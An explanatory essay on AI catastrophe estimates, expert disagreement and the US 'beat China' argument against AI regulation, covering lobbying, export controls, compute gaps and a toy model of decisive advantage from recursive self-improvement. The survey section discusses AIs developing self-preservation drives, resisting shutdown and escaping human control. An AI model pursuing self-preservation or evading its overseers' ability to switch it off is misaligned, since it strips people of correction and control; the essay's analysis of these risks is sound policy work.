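Survey answers depend on how the question is phrased. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate group was asked about the chance of such an outcome from humans' inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so the second median should have been lower. The 5% median is best read as "small but not negligible".

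### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such estimates. The survey reports no p(doom) figures, despite its title. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI for them as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

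| Statement, in brief | All who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
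| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

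The answers formed two clusters. People who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will work, and they wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool." People in the other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent," expected AIs to develop drives of their own and put more weight on safety research. Much of the disagreement about probabilities may therefore be about what kind of thing AI is. Even so, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned, so many of the people who find the warnings overstated don't dismiss the risk.

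Field also asked participants how well they knew some of the ideas behind the warnings. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, and 63% of participants had never heard of it or had heard only the name. For scalable oversight, which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 58% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Among participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

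Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That could be right, but worried people also have more reason to read the research, and people who think its premises are wrong have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The relationship is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only about 25 participants knew scalable oversight well. The most concerned participants, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

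The survey included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated the nine statements again afterwards:

- an excerpt from "Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell sums up fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an influential warning that is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario of the near future
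- a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the baseline

Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the passages. This fits Field's view that these beliefs are hard to shift, but the evidence is weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, after spending under five minutes on it. If they divided evenly, that is about 22 per passage, too few to detect anything but a large effect. One participant complained that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph.

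### How long preparation takes

The estimate of preparation time gets the least attention, although it determines how long a pause would need to be. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", even if AI helps with the safety research. Hubinger's comment that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and isn't clearly on track to have one, supports Lifland. Without a plan, it is hard to estimate how long the work will take.

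The three estimates can be combined using the expert panel's figure of 1.5 percentage points a year and two invented ones: ten years for preparation and a 30% chance of catastrophe without it. If work starts today, AI has about a 15% chance of arriving before it is finished, so the chance of catastrophe is about 4.5%. Delaying the work by a year adds roughly half a percentage point. That is a serious increase in risk and a reason to fund safety research now, but not a reason to pause, because AI would most likely arrive after the work was done.

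If dangerous AI is two years away, the same ten years of preparation would end eight years too late, even if the work began immediately. Only delaying the AI would help, and a six-month pause would cover a sixteenth of the gap. Milder measures would gain even less time. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successors. By Lifland's modelling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anyone who combines a short timeline with a long preparation time should therefore want a halt lasting years, and should argue for that in public instead of a shorter one.

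### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts that machines would soon replace people have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2021.

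Recent forecasts of when AI would gain particular abilities have more often been too late than too early. Murphy and colleagues found that in 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. If the chance was steady from year to year, the experts' forecast implied less than a 10% chance of a solution this soon.

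The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at long software tasks. METR measures this by the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that AI completes 80% of the time. When the spring survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The experts' general outlook has changed much less. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, those who answered both times raised their expectation of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

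*AI 2027* has held up better than its authors expected in 2025, when they were moving their dates back. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding of a doubled pace puts AI research several months ahead of the scenario. By its own measurements, OpenAI also met a target it had announced a year ahead, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

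So a reader in late 2026 should probably move the experts' dates for technical abilities somewhat earlier. It is less clear how much earlier to expect a catastrophe. Hinton wrongly generalized from one ability, reading scans, to a whole job, and it is a much bigger leap from coding and mathematics to the takeover of the world. But a reader could also underestimate the effects of those two abilities, because AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, and an AI that excelled at such research could speed up everything else.

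### Whether the numbers are guesswork

People can learn who forecasts timelines well because the predicted dates eventually arrive, but p(doom) estimates can't be scored this way. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that there is no sound way to calculate such a number. They argue that past cases are no guide, because nothing similar has happened, and that no accepted theory predicts the answer. That leaves forecasters' judgment, and a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at predicting human extinction. Some staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have related doubts and called the extinction warnings vague, according to a BBC report cited in Linford's *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (2026).

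The objection is right about precision, and the 2023 survey's odd result with the narrower question supports it. But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to allow training or stop it. If it allows training, its policy rests on an unstated assumption that the risk is too small to justify a halt.

Such a decision may need only a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose a halt would do 5 units of harm, a catastrophe would do 1,000, and the halt would cut the risk of catastrophe in half (all invented figures). The halt is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1%, so it is worthwhile at both 5% and 25%. LeCun, who puts the risk at 0%, would still disagree, but he and Hubinger would know that they had to settle whether it is above 1%.

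This reply gets weaker as the stakes rise. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of a million units, the halt is worthwhile at any risk above 0.001%, and no forecaster can tell 0.001% from zero. An advocate could then use almost any guess to justify almost any halt. The reply also applies to pause advocates. If they decline to estimate the losses from a halt, they are in effect assuming that those losses are small.

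## The "beat China" argument in United States policy and lobbying

In Washington, opponents of a halt often warn that it would make the United States lose its lead over China, and many of them say the same about ordinary regulation. Companies and officials made this argument years before anyone proposed a pause.

In 2017 China's State Council published a national plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

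Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used competition with China as an argument against privacy rules in 2018, when senators questioned him about the misuse of users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his notes for the hearing, which show that he planned to use the same argument against a very different policy. If a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

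In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and build closer ties with AI companies, and that the United States tighten export controls on chip-making equipment. Many of its members came from the industry that would receive the money. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

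### Two ways to win

After ChatGPT's release, some of Biden's senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so for them winning meant reaching AGI first. They tried to slow China down by limiting its supply of chips, a market that American and allied companies dominated. In January 2025 the administration proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of worldwide limits on access to computing power. It provoked a backlash from allies, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025).

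Trump kept the premise that the United States must beat China in AI, but he reversed much of Biden's policy. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1. David Sacks argued that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Trump also dropped the Diffusion Framework and announced large AI deals with Gulf states.

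David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything from chips to models and applications. He argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. Nvidia, which designs the chips, called export controls "misguided".

Selling advanced chips to a Chinese laboratory is therefore a mistake under Biden's definition but can be a success under David Sacks's. Until people agree on what the contest is about, they can't decide which policy is right by asking which one would beat China.

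Only Biden's definition gives the contest an end date. A country that loses customers can try to win them back, although switching gets expensive once hospitals and ministries have built their systems on another country's technology.

Some of Trump's officials reject the idea that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Anyone who agrees with him can't use decisive strategic advantage to explain why losing to China would be permanent. They need evidence that lost customers rarely come back, and an estimate of how soon the United States would lose them.

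### Andreessen's essay and the California bill

Marc Andreessen published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023, less than three months after the pause letter. He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). He spends most of the essay dismissing other people's fears, then says the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance." In response, he proposes Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." He argues that companies should build AI as fast as they can, that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, and that the government should help American AI dominate everywhere, including inside China.

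Earlier in the essay, Andreessen argues that banning AI would be futile because it is only "math and code" and will soon be everywhere, like air. If so, China will have it too, and open-source releases will give Chinese developers American work for free. He is alarmed because he thinks the Chinese government will use AI to control its people. It could do that even if American companies achieved dominance by outselling Chinese ones with better products, which wouldn't require keeping AI from anyone.

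The writer Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, pointed out that Andreessen questions the motives of AI's critics but never mentions that he gets richer as AI succeeds. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies.

In 2024 the firm campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. It paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, it also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to attack the bill.

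Fortune (2024) reported other objections to the bill. Opponents called it vague, said it left developers afraid of being liable for what their customers did with a model, and feared it would hurt start-ups and open-source developers. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, answered that it was "a light touch, basic safety bill". Readers could check most of these claims against the bill's text, but not the claim about China, which depended on how much the tests would slow American companies and what Chinese companies would do meanwhile.

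OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, the company argued that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve the country's advantage over rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of his bill. OpenAI's argument is stronger than the website's slogan, since fifty sets of state rules could well burden companies more than one federal law. But Congress had not passed such a law, and still hasn't, so rejecting the state bill left neither in place.

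Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, describes the firm's campaign as a "winning crusade". It is hard to know how much the warning about China contributed. Newsom said he objected because the bill singled out large, expensive models without considering whether people used them for anything risky.

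### What OpenAI attached to China

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. He had earlier told a House subcommittee that whichever country brings new technology into war-fighting most quickly and effectively "wins", an argument that also supports buying more from companies like his.

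Two months later, OpenAI (2025) told the White House, in its suggestions for a national AI plan, that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the goal in China's 2017 plan, so OpenAI was treating China's target as a deadline for the United States. A target is weak evidence of when, or whether, China will catch up.

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, including in every policy proposal.

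| What OpenAI asked for | What it wrote about China | What OpenAI stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones | Protection from liability and from laws like SB 1047 |
| Strict export controls on China and looser ones for friendly countries | China will pressure countries that need AI and infrastructure money into adopting its systems | A larger market abroad |
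| A legal right to train AI on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will train on the same works regardless | Fewer lawsuits and licence fees |
| Loans, tax credits and faster permits for data centers and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise flow to projects that the Communist Party backs | Cheaper computing power, sooner |
| Faster government purchasing of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and military | Government contracts |

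Only the export controls would directly hold back Chinese developers. The other measures would help American companies whether or not China was competing, and some have good arguments that don't involve China. For example, OpenAI says that federal security approval for an AI service takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, with no clear evidence that the government's data is safer as a result. If that is right, the government should fix the process regardless of China.

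OpenAI used its most drastic language about copyright. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies had no fair use rights, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is the American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. The worry has some basis, because an American court can't easily stop a laboratory in China from copying books. But American companies without fair use rights could still pay for licences. That would raise their costs, and OpenAI didn't show that it would raise them enough to decide the race.

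*OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) described OpenAI's comments as a bid for relief from both copyright rules and state AI laws. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models and wrote that policy decisions "will determine the outcome" of a "global AI competition". Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful about safety, asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that energy shortages might force American developers to move abroad.

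### The Action Plan and the political funds

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the introduction, prefers this definition of winning. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, also signed it.

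The Trump administration's AI action plan contains more than 90 policy actions, according to a White House press release (2025). Under the plan, agencies are to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. The plan also calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Around this time, Vice President JD Vance warned against "regulating ourselves to death and allowing the Chinese to catch up", according to TRT World's *What’s Trump’s AI action plan and how it tries to put US on top*.

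The plan compares the contest to the space race, which had an end point that everyone could recognise. But no single event would show that the United States had built the largest AI ecosystem, or that it had lost the lead for good. The comparison makes the contest sound more urgent than the plan's definition of winning does.

The plan also shows that White House officials accept some binding rules as compatible with winning. It calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips, possibly including features that reveal a chip's location, and for new controls on components of chip-making machines. The government would test frontier models for national security risks. It would also require research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, because the White House doesn't want to rely on voluntary promises.

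In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to help elect politicians who favour the industry, and to fight measures that it says would let China gain "global AI superiority". Meta launched two funds, one focused on AI policy in California. It also finances the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. The project's chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

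These funds can affect which policies lawmakers consider. A member of Congress who supports a safety bill now has to expect well-funded advertisements accusing her of helping China, regardless of what the bill would do.

### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI creates real national security problems, and he calls the belief that deregulation would solve them the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, every month gained by moving faster adds more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and make rules later. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first with few safeguards makes the country safer overall.

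Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index to argue that an American lead would not last. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri's explanation is that training gets cheaper, companies publish their models, researchers change jobs and secrets leak.

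These figures are weaker evidence than they look. When the best models all approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one model is still much better at harder work. The figures also stop in early 2025. Still, the White House seems to share some of Abiri's view. Its Action Plan recommends studying the dangers of American models partly because adversaries will probably have similar ones "in the near future".

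A short lead could still matter greatly if AI soon starts improving itself. Abiri grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. He replies that rivals could steal or copy the leader's system, and that nobody could recall a misaligned AGI once it was loose.

Abiri argues that regulation often burdens companies less than they claim and sometimes speeds them up. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which companies test products under supervision, and this cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He also argues that Chinese developers face rules too. China has required security assessments since 2023, and Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators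 completed their assessment.

This evidence shows that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation. A 9.9-month drug review would be very slow for AI. The Baidu case also slightly helps Abiri's opponents, because a safety review caused a long delay. Abiri admits that badly designed rules can be costly and cites the banking rules that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

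How long an American lead over China would last under a new law depends on how much the law slows developers. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. If the law slows American developers by 5%, they lose a month of progress every 20 months, and the lead lasts ten years. If it slows them by 50%, the lead lasts one year. Anyone who opposes a rule because it would let China win should therefore estimate how much it would slow developers. OpenAI counted 781 proposed state bills in its 2025 comments but didn't estimate how much they would slow its work.

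Abiri's argument about safety is stronger. He argues that in the near term a country needs rules on labelling, disclosure and liability to limit AI-made propaganda. Within a few years it may need controls that keep AI from helping people make biological weapons, and later it will need checks on AGI before anyone deploys it. Speeding up American laboratories does little to reduce the first two dangers and may make the third worse. But his argument supports these particular rules more than regulation in general, and a privacy law or a rule on hiring software would need a separate defence.

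Abiri thinks talk of an arms race also makes the public less able to deliberate. It turns choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival", so that lenient regulation looks like the only patriotic option. He thinks it weakens agreements between countries too. He describes the declaration that governments issued at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain as containing one binding commitment, which was to meet again. He sees a similar pattern in Beijing, where regulators dropped a planned licensing requirement for generative AI. He calls the result mutually assured deregulation because both countries may end up less safe if each relaxes its rules out of fear of the other.

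Few politicians defend the Regulation Sacrifice in the extreme form that Abiri gives it. Senator Ted Cruz comes close with his advice to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's Democrats, also cited competition with China, but to argue for legislation. When he launched his framework for governing AI in 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game for AI".

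### Interest, sincerity and the officials' case

Most of the companies gain directly from the policies they urge in the name of beating China. Nvidia would sell more chips, Scale AI would win more defense work, and OpenAI and the start-ups Andreessen Horowitz funds would face fewer rules. Anthropic has pressed for tighter chip controls, which hamper its Chinese competitors and cost it little, since it doesn't sell chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, soon started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers.

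None of this proves they are insincere. Someone who believes that AI will decide the balance of power has a good reason to start an AI company or invest in one. A more revealing test is whether their requests change when the facts about China change. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek's success in support of policies they had been lobbying for before DeepSeek was widely known. DeepSeek may have strengthened their case, but it can't have been their original reason for wanting those policies.

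Politicians also benefit from the argument because it is effective. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Several of Trump's officials also came from companies with a stake in AI policy. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks has invested in AI companies.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded research groups whose ideas shaped Biden's chip controls. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Abiri cites his earlier work several times, so the two critical accounts are not fully independent.

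The best case for taking the rivalry seriously comes from officials with no AI product to sell. In his farewell address, five days before he left office, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world on the development of AI" and warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards. Transformer traces much of the work on Biden's export controls to a few advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier worked at Oxford studying threats to humanity's survival.

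Supporters of chip export controls argue that AI can strengthen an army, a spy service and a system of censorship, and that the Chinese government already uses it for these purposes. The United States and its allies have near-monopolies on many steps in making advanced chips. Supporters say that by limiting what they sell, these countries can delay a dangerous rival without weakening any safety rules at home.

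Export controls and deregulation therefore have opposite effects on deliberation. In the test for when waiting is worthwhile, controls are meant to reduce *p*, the chance that the window closes during another month of thought. Deregulation gives up *G*, the benefit of that extra thought, without changing *p*. Someone who sincerely fears a Chinese lead can support both chip controls and careful regulation, as Biden did.

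Controls may work less well than this case assumes. Abiri reports that Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power through the cloud and learned to train good models with less hardware. David Sacks also worries, reasonably, that controls push China to build its own industry, though Nvidia profits when officials believe this. The extra months help only if the government uses them, and Congress has passed no law regulating frontier AI since the controls began in 2022.

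## What the claim of a race with China rests on

A company or official can be perfectly sincere about China and still be mistaken. The claim that the United States can't afford to slow down rests on five premises:

1. China is trying to reach the same goal.
2. China is close behind.
3. Whoever arrives first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Safety rules would cost the United States its lead.
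5. An American win would be safe.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance. A one-in-three chance that the claim is true can still justify expensive precautions when so much is at stake. But people who repeat the claim rarely defend more than one or two of the premises.

### What China is aiming for

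China's government openly wants to lead in AI. The State Council's AI+ Initiative, launched in August 2025, calls for an adoption rate above 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and above 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, also gives AI priority. The Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* concludes that Beijing "undoubtedly wants" China to become the global AI superpower. It probably does, but a country could grow very powerful by putting AI into every factory and hospital, without building AGI.

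Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. If a shortage of chips is part of the reason, they might pursue AGI harder once they had more chips.

Some heads of Chinese companies talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate aim. But by January 2026 Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of catching up with the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). They may have meant it, though boasting would also have invited tighter export controls.

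Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and largely agree. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it intends to reach superintelligence first. By contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an American body, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024.

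Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that China is known to be racing for superintelligence and world dominance, but he doesn't deny that the two countries compete over AI. Wu's speech is weak evidence against him, because it describes an executive's ambition for his company rather than a state plan.

Rendall and colleagues also cite US permission for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington isn't racing consistently. That follows if winning means reaching AGI first. But David Sacks holds that winning means the world runs on American technology, and by that definition selling chips to China is a way to race.

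Public silence is also weak evidence that China has no crash programme, because a government running one in secret would keep quiet too. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. China's leaders could also make AGI a national goal at short notice, and would find companies that already want to build it. Rendall and colleagues accept that this could happen, and fear that American talk of a race could prompt it.

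An American planner shouldn't rely much on what Beijing says. China's capacity to build in the next few years is better evidence, and satellite images can show some of it.

### How far behind China is

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is based on satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units on the buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably in the racks.

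The Horinger site in China has an estimated computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has today. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

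Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China. It will be hard for China to close that gap with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's 2028 supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. China has an advantage in electricity, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say could help it narrow the gap, but more electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

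The models are much closer than the hardware. Many of China's best models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows each day until a better open model appears.

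Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in hacking ability, which matters more to an army than a general score. Wang thinks American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. In contrast, AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes a 2026 Stanford study's finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead".

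People disagree partly because they measure the lag at different times. If Moonshot releases a major model every six months, each 64 days behind at release, its lag grows to about eight months just before the next release and averages about five. Someone who looks on release day will think China has almost caught up. Other Chinese companies release models between Moonshot's, so the country's lag is shorter than Moonshot's. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best unreleased systems is unknown.

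American policy may now be widening the gap. A licensing rule that took effect on 19 November targets Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. In that case, on the same assumptions as before, its average lag would grow from five months to eight. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

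DeepSeek's flagship model is also stalled, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported earlier that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that this could undercut the chip controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking distillation, which puts a second constraint on Chinese developers. According to The Business Times, the two companies' safeguards are part of the reason Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is late with its next flagship model.

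Because of distillation, the gap between American and Chinese models seems a poor guide to what would happen if the United States slowed down. A company that learns from American models can follow closely without being able to lead, and it would have less to learn from if those models stopped improving. China would probably keep advancing during an American pause, but more slowly than it has recently.

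### How a lead would become lasting power

A few months' lead could matter enormously in AI if recursive self-improvement begins, though it matters little in most industries. Rendall and colleagues describe how the gains could spread from software to chip design and manufacturing.

In a toy model, an AI's ability is inversely proportional to the time left before a runaway improvement, and one country is three months ahead. When the leader has 12 months to go, its rival has 15, so the leader's AI is only 1.25 times as able. When the leader has one month to go, the rival has four, and the ratio is 4. With a week to go, it is about 14. The best reason for taking even short delays seriously is that, in this model, a small gap can become a huge one, and a three-month delay could give the other side the advantage.

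But a rival that is three months behind still gets an equally able AI three months later, unless the leader prevents it. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader therefore has to use its superiority very quickly. It might cripple the rival's laboratories with cyberattacks, find the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Cyberattacks might take only days, but a missile defence needs factories, and sceptics quoted by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

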